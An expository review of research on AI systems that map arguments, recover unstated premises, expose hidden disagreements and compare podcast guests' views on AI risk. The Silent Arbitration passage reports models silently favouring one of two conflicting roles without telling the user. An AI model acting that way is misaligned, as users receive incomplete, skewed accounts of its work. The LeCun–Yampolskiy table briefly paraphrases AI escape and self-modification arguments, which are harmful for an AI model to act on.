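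Pirozelli and colleagues tested a system that maps whole arguments. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it identified 92.5% of the conclusions. It also got 80.6% of the links right, counting only arguments in which it had found at least two of the textbook's passages. On the student essays, its F1 for finding passages was only 0.33, mostly because a passage had to begin and end exactly where the annotators' did. When the researchers accepted a 60% overlap, the score rose to about 0.82.

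Linking the essays' passages was a bigger problem. Even when given the annotators' own passages, the system had an F1 of 0.23 for links. On medical abstracts, which are much shorter, its F1 was 0.52. The maps also varied considerably between runs, so anyone using a single map should check whether a second run gives the same links.

These systems are therefore good at listing what someone said but much less reliable at working out how the claims in a long argument relate to each other. None of the tests used the strongest models available in late 2026, so the scores are better evidence of which parts of the task are hard than of what the best models can now do.

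### When the text is unfamiliar

A model's score on a familiar corpus may be a poor guide to its performance on a new one. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) collected 17 English datasets of sentences that people had labelled as argument or not. They trained four models on each dataset and tested them on all the others.

The average F1 was 0.79 when the training and test sentences came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, 97% of the scores were below that average, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5. Guessing would score about 0.5, because each test set had equal numbers of arguments and non-arguments. Training on 16 datasets and testing on the remaining one helped somewhat, with averages between 0.63 and 0.66.

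To test what the models had learned, Feger and colleagues deleted punctuation and words such as "because", "therefore" and "should", removing about half the words in each sentence. One sentence about transport became "increase routes people transport easily". Across all pairs of datasets, the average score of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, fell only from 0.58 to 0.56, and the score of a related model, RoBERTa, did not fall. The scores should have fallen much further if the models had been recognizing how people give reasons. The models had apparently learned which subjects tended to come up in arguments in a given dataset. Such a model might treat any sentence about parking as an argument because parking came up in the arguments it was trained on.

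Some of the decline occurs because the datasets use different definitions. In one, a sentence counts as an argument if it contains certain expressions, such as "so", "if" or "but". Models scored 0.96 on that dataset after training on it, but no more than 0.57 after training on the other 16. Other datasets define a claim as a conclusion, or as a stance on a topic. A model that had correctly learned one definition would score lower under another.

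All four of Feger and colleagues' models belong to the BERT family. They are far smaller than today's leading language models and need training on labelled examples before they can do the task. A large model that works from written instructions has less opportunity to pick up one dataset's quirks, so the study does not show that such models have the same weakness.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on larger models, using 46 tasks from 33 datasets. GPT-4.1 did best on the mining tasks, with an average F1 of 0.60 when its prompt included four examples. The researchers also trained several open models on all but one of the tasks and tested them on the remaining one.

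Leaving a task out of training lowered the score more for some tasks than for others. Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model scored 0.91 at detecting personal attacks in place of arguments after training on that task, and 0.89 after training only on the others. It scored 0.27 at dividing web comments into argument and non-argument with direct training, and 0.17 without. Both web comment scores are low partly because the passages had to match exactly, but the gap between them suggests that training on other corpora did not teach the model where arguments begin and end in this one.

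Nobody has a labelled corpus of letters about Ana and Ben's high street, so the council should test a model before relying on it to map a few hundred of them. Two people should independently map the same 30 letters, and the council should then compare how closely the model agrees with each person to how closely the two people agree with each other.

### Why a good map can miss the crux

Even a perfect map of Ben's letter would not show which of his reasons is his crux. It would link both the lost trade and the short consultation to the same conclusion, though only the lost trade is a crux for him. A careful reader might guess that trade matters more to him, because he comes back to the shops when he dismisses the cleaner air, but people also repeat reasons they expect others to find persuasive.

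A model can't learn from these corpora to distinguish the reasons a text presents from the reasons the writer's belief depends on, because annotators mark only the first kind. Some of the writers may not even have held the view they defended. Stab and Gurevych took their essays from a forum where students often post to practise for language tests. These students may argue for whichever side is easier to write about, so an essay can have a clear conclusion and three well-supported claims without containing a crux.

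A writer's most important reason can also end up in a minor position on a map. *AMELIA* (Savingy and Yun, 2025) reproduces an annotated text in which a Berliner complains that sorting rubbish is a nuisance, replies that Germany produces too much waste and burns resources it should recycle, and concludes that Berliners should lead the way in sorting it. In the annotators' map, the complaint attacks the conclusion, and the points about waste undercut the complaint. No support link connects the points about waste to the conclusion, although they are the only reasons the writer gives for sorting rubbish. A program that looked for cruxes only among the conclusion's direct supports would find none.

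Stab and Gurevych's format has a different limitation: each map is a tree, so a premise can support only one other passage. This suits most student essays, but not an argument like Cara's, in which all six reasons might depend on one assumption about traffic. If she wrote that assumption down, a tree would attach it to only one of the six and make it look minor. A map that allowed several links from one premise would show that all six reasons could fail if the assumption were false.

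A good mining score isn't strictly necessary for finding a crux either. If Ben is available, someone can skip the mapping and ask him what would change his mind. Many of the errors that lower a model's score also wouldn't make the crux harder to find. Ben's crux is the same whether a model calls the loss of trade a claim or a premise, and whether or not it includes the word "because" in the passage.

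Other errors do matter. If a model reverses a link, it will present Ben as arguing for the closure. If it leaves out the loss of trade, nobody working from its list will think to ask him about it. An invented reason matters less if someone checks the list with Ben, who can say he never thought that. When a model's only job is to supply candidates for a crux, it should therefore include doubtful passages, even though this would lower its score on most of these benchmarks.

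## Finding premises and disagreements that nobody states

Ben's argument about lost trade depends on the unstated premise that drivers who can't park outside will shop elsewhere. A perfect map of his letter would omit this premise, but it may be what he and Ana disagree about. Ana could accept every fact in the letter and still expect takings not to fall, because she thinks the drivers will park at the edge of town and walk.

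### Why the important premise goes missing

Philosophers call an argument with an unstated part an enthymeme. People use them partly to save time. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, relate this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should give no more information than the conversation requires. If Ben thinks everybody knows what drivers do, he has no reason to mention it.

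People also leave out premises that listeners would reject if they were stated. Pastor and Oostdijk describe research on Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly didn't object when a slogan implied that the left would introduce property taxes or open the borders. When pilot versions stated the same claims outright, people immediately objected and found them implausible.

An unstated premise may matter more than the stated ones. One of Pastor and Oostdijk's examples is a person who refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because they want to have babies one day. The person never mentions the disputed premise, that vaccines cause infertility, and states only a wish that nobody would dispute.

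### Several premises fit the same gap

Even a simple argument can have more than one missing premise. Suppose someone argues that you should take an umbrella because rain is forecast. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) complete this argument with the rule that one should take an umbrella if the forecast predicts rain. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) complete nearly the same argument with the premise that it is bad to get wet.

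The rule about forecasts only joins the stated reason to the conclusion. Anyone can complete any argument this way, so completing it doesn't show what the speaker believes. If a model gave Ben's hidden premise as "if most customers drive here, the shops would lose trade", it would be correct, but the answer wouldn't help Ana.

More informative candidates for Ben include:

- Drivers who can't park outside will go to another town.
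- Drivers spend more than people who walk, so losing even a few would hurt.
- People who now avoid the street because of its traffic won't come to replace them.

Ana might accept the premise about spending and reject the one about replacement. If a model picks the wrong premise, she and Ben will look for the wrong evidence. The model may also pick a premise that is easier to refute than the one Ben holds.

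To narrow the choice, Pastor and Oostdijk asked annotators to name the familiar pattern of reasoning behind an argument, such as condemning someone for a wrongful act, and use it to fill in the missing premise. The annotators read 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration, and most found doing this for more than two hours a day excruciating. Their agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was moderate, with an alpha of 0.516, and depended heavily on which annotators were working together. Some who chose the same label had different missing premises in mind.

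Models can produce candidate premises much faster. Feng and Hunter give DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim, tell it whether the claim follows from the premise or contradicts it, and ask for one or six statements linking the two. Other software translates all the statements into logical formulas, treating phrases with similar meanings as the same. A solver then checks whether it would be contradictory to accept the premise and linking statements but deny the claim. If so, the claim follows.

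This check can expose a gap in a chain of reasoning, but it can't show that Ben believes any of the steps. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes an earlier version, in which the researchers also had the model write "unhelpful" premises that break the link between premise and claim. A model that can write either kind of premise on request needs other evidence to tell which kind the speaker would supply.

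### Choosing between two premises

In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) built a test in which the task is to choose which of two premises makes a reason support a claim. With the other premise, the same reason supports the opposite claim. They took the arguments from readers' comments in debates on the *New York Times* website and paid online workers to write the premises. For example, one commenter thought declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence. This reason supports a ban if most house cats face enemies, but it supports keeping declawing legal if they don't.

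People chose correctly 79.8% of the time on average, and those with extensive training in reasoning scored 90.9%. Knowing the topic made no significant difference. The best of the original models scored 56%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. In a public competition on the same test, *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018), the best system reached 71.2%. BERT then reached 77%, almost as good as people without training.

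Niven and Kao found that this result came from word cues. In 64% of the questions, only one of the two premises contained the word "not", and choosing that premise was right 61% of the time. BERT could combine many such cues. When they trained and tested it on the two premises, without the claim or the reason, it still scored up to 71%. Nobody can identify the correct premise without the claim, so a model that didn't use word cues would have scored about 50%.

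They then added a copy of each question with the claim reversed, which made the other premise correct. In one original question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it, and the correct premise is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. In the copy, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the correct premise is that all other search engines do redirect to it. Any word that pointed to the right answer in the original pointed to the wrong one in the copy. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average to 50%.

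These scores don't measure what today's much larger models can do. But anyone who tests models on choosing cruxes should repeat the check, because if a model can pick Ben's crux from a list without seeing his letter, the list itself contains clues to the answer.

### Rebuilding moral arguments

To find Ben's crux, a model must write the premise itself. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave models passages from encyclopedia articles on moral philosophy. In some questions the model had to list the premises behind a given conclusion, and in others it had to supply the conclusion from given premises.

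Kierans and colleagues scored the answers with F1, as in argument mining. Its two parts are precision, the share of a model's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct answers that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Ben's argument has three hidden premises and a model lists six candidates, two of them correct, its precision is 33%, its recall 67% and its F1 44%. Listing more candidates tends to raise recall and lower precision.

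Twelve leading models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. Kierans and colleagues suspected that the models were declining to engage with moral theories they had been trained to resist, so they read the reasoning of one model, Claude Opus 4.5. The model was attempting the task but losing points for the form of its answers. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the answer key had one. They also split a conclusion such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two, and could score zero because neither half matched the whole. Sometimes they stated a conclusion more generally than the key did.

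Telling a model how many premises to list raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.49 to 0.67. The original scores therefore understate what the models can do. But in a real dispute, nobody can tell a model how many premises Ben left out.

The test is also only weak evidence about unstated premises, because the premises had to come from the passage. When Kierans and colleagues removed the passage from the questions about conclusions, scores barely fell and often rose, probably because the models already knew these famous arguments. The models can't have already known Ben's argument. The researchers also had no human scores for comparison, and their automated grader's scores agreed only moderately with a person's.

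### Agreement that hides a disagreement

Two people can also disagree without knowing it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, give the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to "go learn Torch" before debugging it. The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, but the lead meant an older system written in Lua. The transcript contains no objection or hesitation for a model to detect. Asking them whether they disagree wouldn't help either, because both would say no.

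Liu and colleagues have a model write multiple-choice questions about what the participants agreed on, using only the transcript and each person's public role and background. The participants answer alone, and if they choose different options, they have a disagreement they did not voice. The model only has to identify where people might differ, because their answers show whether they do.

To measure how well this works, the researchers needed conversations whose hidden disagreements they already knew. They had GPT-5.4 invent pairs of colleagues with private goals and assumptions, plant disagreements between them, and write a meeting in which neither person spells out what they mean. The test used 300 of these dialogues. Gemini 3 Flash played the participants, with access to their private thoughts. When their answers differed, GPT-5.4 judged whether the difference was real, had stayed hidden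 in the meeting, and was not a repeat. It also judged whether the difference matched a planted disagreement.

Here precision is the share of questions that reveal a planted disagreement, and recall is the share of planted disagreements that the questions reveal. Questions that reveal a genuine disagreement nobody planted don't count for or against the model. The table gives average F1 scores.

| | Listing disagreements directly | Writing questions | Writing questions with private information |
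|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2% | 49.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 43.0% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 28.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | – | 51.8% | – |

All nine models that Liu and colleagues tried both ways did better with questions. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, first on GPT-5.4's successful questions and then by rewarding it for a high F1. After training, it did about as well as GPT-5.4, and the 2.3-point difference between them was not statistically significant.

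A question's answer options matter as much as its topic. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to pick the four most ambiguous expressions in a dialogue and ask about those, its F1 was only 9.7%. It often found the right expression but offered general dictionary senses as options, so both people's meanings fell under one option and they gave the same answer.

In one dialogue, Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, agree to reduce "redundant output" from a system that flags insider trading. Nina means duplicate cases in the analysts' queue, while Leo means repeated links in the underlying data. The trained model exposed all four planted disagreements with five questions. GPT-5.4 asked twelve questions and exposed none of them, though three of its questions revealed other real differences.

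### What the transcript doesn't contain

The last column of the table gives the models' scores when they could also read the participants' private goals, assumptions and thoughts. Even the untrained Qwen3-8B then scored 76.4%, far above the best model without this information. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is missing information. However, the design explains part of the jump, because GPT-5.4 invented the private assumptions and the planted disagreements together, so a model that reads the assumptions has nearly been given the answers.

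Some kinds of disagreement were harder to find than others. Suppose Ana and Ben have settled on a six-month trial closure. For each kind of disagreement, the table shows how they could still differ, the recall of the two best models in the synthetic dialogues, and how common it was among disagreements that people confirmed in real meetings.

| What differs | Example | GPT-5.4 | Trained model | Share in real meetings |
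|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | Is a street that admits taxis "closed"? | 61.5% | 49.1% | 18.1% |
| Which thing a phrase refers to | Which of two car parks is "the car park"? | 35.8% | 37.4% | 2.6% |
| Standard for success | Does the trial "work" if takings hold up, or if residents like it? | 67.1% | 65.4% | 31.9% |
| Scope | Does the closure include the side streets? | 61.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% |
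| What is already settled | Has the council paid for extra buses? | 51.7% | 56.9% | 7.8% |
| Method | Will the council measure takings from tills or a survey? | 58.8% | 58.1% | 20.7% |

Both models were worst at noticing when two people meant different things by the same phrase. Such mismatches were rare in the real meetings, where people differed most often over what would count as success.

### Eighteen real meetings

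Liu and colleagues also tried the method on 18 working meetings with 43 participants, mostly researchers and engineers. Three models each wrote a set of questions from the transcript. The participants answered all three sets without knowing which model had written them. When their answers to a question differed, they marked whether it revealed a genuine disagreement that had stayed hidden in the meeting.

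The trained model found 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. This result is better evidence for the trained model than its benchmark score, because it was trained on synthetic dialogues like those in the benchmark, with the same model simulating the participants in both. Of the 43 people in the meetings, 27 thought the trained model's questions were the best.

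However, a disagreement counted as confirmed if just one participant marked it as genuine. Requiring a majority lowers the trained model's figure to 1.89 hidden disagreements per meeting, and requiring everyone to agree still leaves 1.22. Liu and colleagues prefer the looser rule because sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognize the disagreement. That is plausible, but participants may also be too willing to confirm a disagreement when a question has just divided them.

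Nobody checked whether these disagreements would have changed anyone's decision, so some may not matter. Ana and Ben could differ over which side streets the trial includes without either caring much.

An experiment with teams of AI agents gives some evidence that finding such differences can improve decisions. In the HiddenBench test, each agent holds some information that the others lack. Teams of Qwen3-8B agents solved 24.6% of the problems after an ordinary discussion, and 35.4% when the trained model's questions could prompt them to go back and discuss their differences. With the untrained model's questions, they held about as many extra rounds of discussion but solved only 27.7%. The content of the extra discussion therefore seems to have mattered more than its length, although the gap between 27.7% and 35.4% is only five of the 65 problems.

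### Cannot know, does not notice, does not say

A model might summarize Ana and Ben's meeting as an agreement to extend the closure if the trial succeeds, without mentioning that they define success differently. The model may have lacked the information to detect this difference, missed it despite having the information, or detected it and left it out.

Better reasoning won't help a model work out what Ana and Ben each have in mind if that information isn't available to it. In another of Liu and colleagues' dialogues, two coworkers at an investment firm agree to run an "internal pilot". One expects a simulation and the other expects to invest real money, and nothing in the transcript indicates which either of them means. A model can still detect that the phrase could mean either and generate a clarifying question. GPT-5.4 did so, but the answer options it offered were so poorly designed that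 both people chose the same one.

A model can also miss something it has enough information to suspect. Given the same transcripts and profiles, the untrained Qwen3-8B found 23.3% of the planted disagreements and the trained version found 53.9%. Nearly half of the newly found disagreements concerned points the untrained model never asked about. Training could not have revealed the participants' private thoughts, so the model must have learned where people in such conversations tend to differ.

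In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) studied models that don't mention a conflict they can recognize. The researchers told five models to take on two opposing roles at once, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser, without saying which should take priority. They then either asked the models directly whether the roles were compatible or made an ordinary request, such as for advice on whether to bet a day's income at the horse races.

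| | Direct question | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| States that the roles are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentions only a tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| Mentions no conflict | 4% | 50% |

In 45% of their answers to ordinary requests, the models followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of those still leaned to one side. When a model had to represent both a buyer and a seller, for example, most of its compromises favoured the buyer. A user who asked for a balanced answer would have had no warning of this.

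Lee and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, so the strongest ones may report conflicts more often. Their results also don't show that the models detected the conflict while answering. A direct question about compatibility hints at the conflict, so a model may detect it only then. A vaguer question, such as whether the model was unable to follow any of its instructions fully, would reveal less. If the model named the conflict in reply, it would be more likely to have detected it while answering and not reported it.

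If the model notices conflicts but doesn't mention them, the council can require every summary to list unresolved conflicts. If it doesn't notice them, a better model or training like Liu and colleagues' could help. If it cannot know what Ana and Ben mean by success, someone has to ask each of them separately before the trial begins.

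## Comparing two arguments and naming the kind of disagreement

Once a model has listed the premises on each side of a dispute, it can look for conflicts between the two lists. Koçak and colleagues applied their system for this, PEEL (Premise Extraction using an Ensemble of LLMs), to the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews mostly about science and technology. The guests gave separate interviews, so PEEL has to identify their disagreements without any exchange between them.

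Two models, Claude and DeepSeek, carry out each task separately. A third model, GPT-4.1, then checks both answers against the source material and chooses one, combines them or replaces both.

### From an interview to a list of premises

The corpus covers almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Because an interview can last three hours, the models first summarize what each guest said about the effects of AI, leaving out what Fridman said. They then extract the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one. They label each premise as one of the five kinds introduced earlier and mark whether the guest stated it. They also record how the premises support a conclusion, such as when two support it only in combination.

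This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, most of them with four to seven premises. The arguments for 76% of the conclusions included at least one implicit premise. The models marked 42.5% of values and 39.7% of definitions as implicit, compared with about 9% of present facts and 5% of forecasts. Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers leave values and definitions unstated because they consider them self-evident.

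These percentages depend on what the models counted as missing. The models treated each speaker as trying to be coherent, and added whatever seemed necessary to complete the argument. As with Ben's letter, an added premise may not be the one the guest had in mind.

### From two lists to a set of divergences

Koçak and colleagues chose three topics: existential risk, employment and human relationships. For each topic, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models processed each pair in three steps.

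1. Check that the conclusions conflict. If one person could hold both, the models drop the pair.
2. Find the divergences. The models list them and label each one by kind. "Takings might fall" and "takings might hold up" would not count, because both can be true.
3. Separate roots from derivatives. The models imagine the speakers settling one divergence and judge whether any of the others would disappear.

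The models classified the conclusions as conflicting in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, 37% on employment and 26% on relationships. An optimist who says that chatbots comfort lonely people and a pessimist who says that companies will exploit people's attachment to chatbots can both be right.

The models can also report that they found no divergence, so they don't have to invent one. For example, they judged that conclusions from the economist Paul Krugman and the AI researcher Andrew Ng conflicted. Krugman concluded that current automation is much like earlier kinds, and Ng that talk about controlling advanced AI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. But Krugman's premises were about how fast automation is eliminating jobs, and Ng's were about which problems deserve attention, so the models recorded no divergence.

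### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun thinks that gradual development and countermeasures can manage the risks from AI, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found 15 premises in LeCun's argument and 8 in Yampolskiy's. The only one they marked as implicit was Yampolskiy's premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.

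The table paraphrases the seven divergences.

| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will emerge gradually | AI will keep improving, start to modify itself and encounter malevolent people | Forecast | Root |
| Good AI systems can counter rogue ones | An existential catastrophe allows no second chance | Causal | Root |
| New technologies have always led to countermeasures | An existential catastrophe allows no second chance | Present fact | Root |
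| Developers can add guardrails as AI improves | Permanent safety would need software with no bugs for a century or more | Causal | Derivative |
| Developers can build in rules such as "obey humans" | Verification can never give complete certainty | Present fact | Derivative |
| Better AI is more controllable, and so safer | AI that modifies itself can keep parts of its code elsewhere | Causal | Derivative |
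| Making AI safe is like improving turbojets | Making AI safe is like building a perpetual motion machine | Causal | Derivative |

The models traced all four derivative disagreements to the one about gradual progress. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the dispute comes down to three researchable questions. They do not see it as a clash of values, because both men consider extinction unacceptable.

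The table makes the dispute much easier to follow than two long interviews would, but parts of it are doubtful. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because AI could become superintelligent gradually and still modify itself and encounter malevolent people. The derivative divergences also may not depend on these forecasts. If Yampolskiy came to expect gradual progress, he could still believe that verification never gives certainty, and he and LeCun would still disagree about guardrails.

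The other two roots of the disagreement may be the same, because in both a claim of LeCun's conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. If they agreed about whether people could recover from AI's worst failures, they might settle both.

Even their conclusions may be compatible. Nobody can guarantee that a turbojet will never fail, yet most people consider the risk of flying manageable. Someone could similarly believe both that the risks of AI are manageable and that permanent control can't be guaranteed. Yampolskiy might reply that only a guarantee is good enough when extinction is possible. That is a view about how much risk is acceptable, so the dispute would be partly about values. Comparing the two lists of premises could not reveal this, because neither contains a value.

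### What kinds of premise divide the speakers

Speakers state many facts, so many of their disagreements might be factual for that reason alone. To allow for this, Koçak and colleagues compare the roots with a base rate, the share of each kind among all the premises in a pair of arguments. For LeCun and Yampolskiy, 12 of the 23 premises are present facts, so the base rate for facts is 52%, but one of their three roots, or 33%, concerns a present fact. Forecasts make up 13% of their premises and 33% of their roots.

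The next table gives the average share of roots for each topic, with the base rate in brackets.

| | Existential risk | Employment | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Causal claims | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Definitions | 4% (5%) | 0.2% (2%) | 10% (4%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |

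On existential risk, forecasts and causal claims make up about two-thirds of the roots, but only 39% of the premises. To see what the causal disputes are about, Koçak and colleagues had the models group arguments that describe the same mechanism. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would displace humanity. Ten speakers made the most common optimistic argument, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Several optimists also argue that AI will have no drive to dominate because people design it, whereas human drives evolved.

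On employment, nearly half the roots are forecasts. Many optimists expect new jobs to replace old ones, as they have in the past, while some pessimists think AI will break this pattern. Values matter more in a few cases. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but the models found four roots of disagreement between them. Two are causal: whether the gains will be widely shared, and whether the job market will recover without new policies. The other two are about values: whether the change is desirable overall, and whether it calls for urgent action if it benefits people on average but harms many of them.

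Relationships are the topic with the largest share of disagreements about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, says that 80% of its conversations make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute this figure in his interview, but he prefers real human contact and finds AI's growing presence on dating apps concerning. The models classified all three differences between Kuyda and Huberman as disagreements about values, and more data on users' moods would be unlikely to settle them.

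Koçak and colleagues say that values and definitions play a distinctively larger role in the debate about relationships. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 255 pairs with a divergence came from only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions. Since the same conclusion appears in many pairs, a few unusual ones could change the result. When the researchers allowed for this repetition, values and definitions exceeded their base rates by an amount within the range expected from chance.

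The low share of factual roots also doesn't show that the speakers agree about the facts. If one guest cites a fact and the other never mentions it, the models have no conflict to record. Dalio also appeared earlier (episode 54) than Altman (episode 367), so they may have expected different things from AI partly because they had seen different AI systems.

Some disagreements don't fit any of the five kinds. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that claims about existential risk are speculation because nobody can test them, while Yudkowsky describes a specific way that an AI could escape human control. The models labelled their disagreement about testability as factual. Koçak and colleagues consider it partly a dispute about what counts as evidence, and acknowledge that their categories don't distinguish such disputes from disagreements about the world. The missing category may matter in debates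 about existential risk, because participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also disagreed about how much weight to give long theoretical arguments.

### What people checked

Two doctoral students independently extracted the arguments from 30 of the summaries, then reviewed the models' versions. In a first test, which used output from November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In a second, which used output from June 2026, one or both had reservations about 4 of 200, and neither found any invented content.

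This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary, but weaker evidence that they captured what the guests said, because the models also wrote the summaries. The students were also lenient about some differences. One student had listed Ng's claim that AI would increase inequality as a separate conclusion, while the models had used it as a premise. The student reasonably did not count this as an omission. However, the system pairs only conclusions, so it would never compare this claim directly with an opposing conclusion about inequality.

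For the divergences and the roots, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another. They do not report a similar human check, and they did not ask LeCun, Yampolskiy or any other guest whether the analysis was right.

| | Existential risk | Employment | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models agreed on whether the conclusions conflict | 86.4% | 75.7% | 73.1% |
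| Claude and DeepSeek both found a divergence on the final list | 74.2% | 69.3% | 70.9% |
| They also located it in the same premises | 59.9% | 57.1% | 55.1% |
| Both matched the final decision on whether it was a root | 72.5% | 80.0% | 86.5% |

The agreement about roots is less impressive than it looks, because most divergences on the final lists were roots (65% on existential risk). If Claude and DeepSeek had each labeled a random 65% of those divergences as roots, they would have agreed about 55% of the time. They in fact agreed about 73.5% of the time, counting the 1% of cases in which GPT-4.1 overruled them both. This gives a kappa of about 0.42, which is only moderate agreement.

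One published example suggests that a human check would find mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg concludes that the digital and physical worlds will blend, and that holograms will become as common as physical objects. The historian Yuval Noah Harari concludes that machines designed to capture human intimacy could destroy the foundations of society if nobody regulates them. One person could easily believe both, so the models should have dropped this pair at the start, but they listed three divergences and labeled two of them roots.

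PEEL may not work equally well on other groups' disputes. Koçak and colleagues developed its instructions by repeatedly reading cases where Claude and DeepSeek differed and rewriting the prompts that had caused the differences. They say anyone who applies the method to other models or debates will have to do the same. A council with letters about a high street would need people to check a sample of the divergences as well as the extracted arguments.

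### When a dispute about values looks causal

Models can also agree because they all make the same mistake, and an earlier experiment gives some reason to suspect one. In *LLMs as mediators*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell a disagreement about what causes what from a disagreement about what is right. They used vignettes (short scenarios written for an experiment) and compared the models' answers with people's answers.

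Suppose Ana and Ben agree on how far takings would fall but disagree about whether a quiet street is worth the loss. A reader of their conversation should report a large moral disagreement and almost no causal one.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both understood the distinction between causal and moral disagreement much as people do. But when they diagnosed a conversation in which the disagreement was moral, they overestimated the causal disagreement and underestimated the moral one, compared with people. GPT-4's errors were especially large when the rating scale used concrete language about the issue. GPT-3.5 performed worse than both GPT-4 and people, whichever scale was used.

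If PEEL's models share this bias, they could find too many causal disputes and too few about values. This is an inference, because the experiment used older models and a different task. But GPT-4.1, which makes PEEL's final decisions, comes from the same developer as the two models in the experiment, and the bias would skew the results in the direction that Koçak and colleagues report.

The comparison of Zuckerberg and Harari shows how PEEL can present a value judgment as a fact. Harari describes AI systems that capture intimacy as psychological and social weapons of mass destruction. The models labelled this as a present fact, and so labelled his disagreement with Zuckerberg about these systems as factual. But calling something a weapon of mass destruction condemns it. Koçak and colleagues describe the two roots as "facts of a particular kind", about what these systems are and what they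 are for.

On existential risk, values make up 11% of the roots, below their base rate of 17%, so they seem to divide these speakers less often than the speakers' premises would suggest. A small bias could account for this gap, which would disappear if about one in seven of the causal roots were really about values. The finding that causal disputes are common is much sturdier, because more than a third of the causal roots would have to be about values before values overtook causal claims as the most common kind.

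There are also reasons to doubt that the bias is large. PEEL's models label individual premises, which is closer to the part of the experiment that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well. Claude and DeepSeek also contribute to each decision. The models can recognize a dispute about values, since they found one between Kuyda and Huberman. And if they mislabelled values when extracting premises, that would lower both the base rate and the share of roots, so the comparison between the two would be less affected.

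Koçak and colleagues respond to the related objection that speakers leave their values unstated, so a system that reads only their words will mistake silence for agreement. The first of their two defences is that PEEL recovers implicit premises, including many values, which can then appear as divergences. This helps, but it can't show that the models recover every value that matters. The models added no values to LeCun's or Yampolskiy's argument, although the two men may disagree because they hold different views about acceptable risk.

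Their other defence is that the 2023 adversarial collaboration also traced the dispute over existential risk to forecasts and causal beliefs more than to morals, and its participants had weeks to bring up unstated values. This defence is stronger because it doesn't rely on a language model's labels. However, the collaboration didn't cover employment or relationships, so it can't support PEEL's results on those topics.

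GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now far behind the best models, and the bias may have shrunk or disappeared in newer ones. It would be easy to test whether it affects PEEL by giving the same vignettes to Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. It would also help to have people label a few hundred of PEEL's causal roots without seeing the models' answers. If they labeled many of them as disagreements about values, the researchers could correct the percentages.

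### Debates, courts and ready-made worldviews

*Conch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for debaters and coaches who study past competitions, where the rules are clearer than in a podcast. The paper defines a clash point as the fundamental disagreement from which the others derive, which is much like a root. OpenAI's o1 model reads the whole transcript, lists the clash points and the smaller disagreements under them, and then marks the passages that discuss each one.

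Chen and colleagues had a model assign passages to clash points in three debates in Chinese and English. Against three experts' own labels, the model's average precision was 92.7%, so when it assigned a passage to a clash point, it was usually right. This doesn't show that it chose the right clash points or found them all.

Chen and colleagues also had 27 debaters and coaches analyse a debate, which included listing its clash points. People using the tool took 51 minutes on average, compared with 76 for those watching a video and 94 for those reading a transcript. Everyone completed the tasks, but the researchers do not report whether people using the tool produced better lists.

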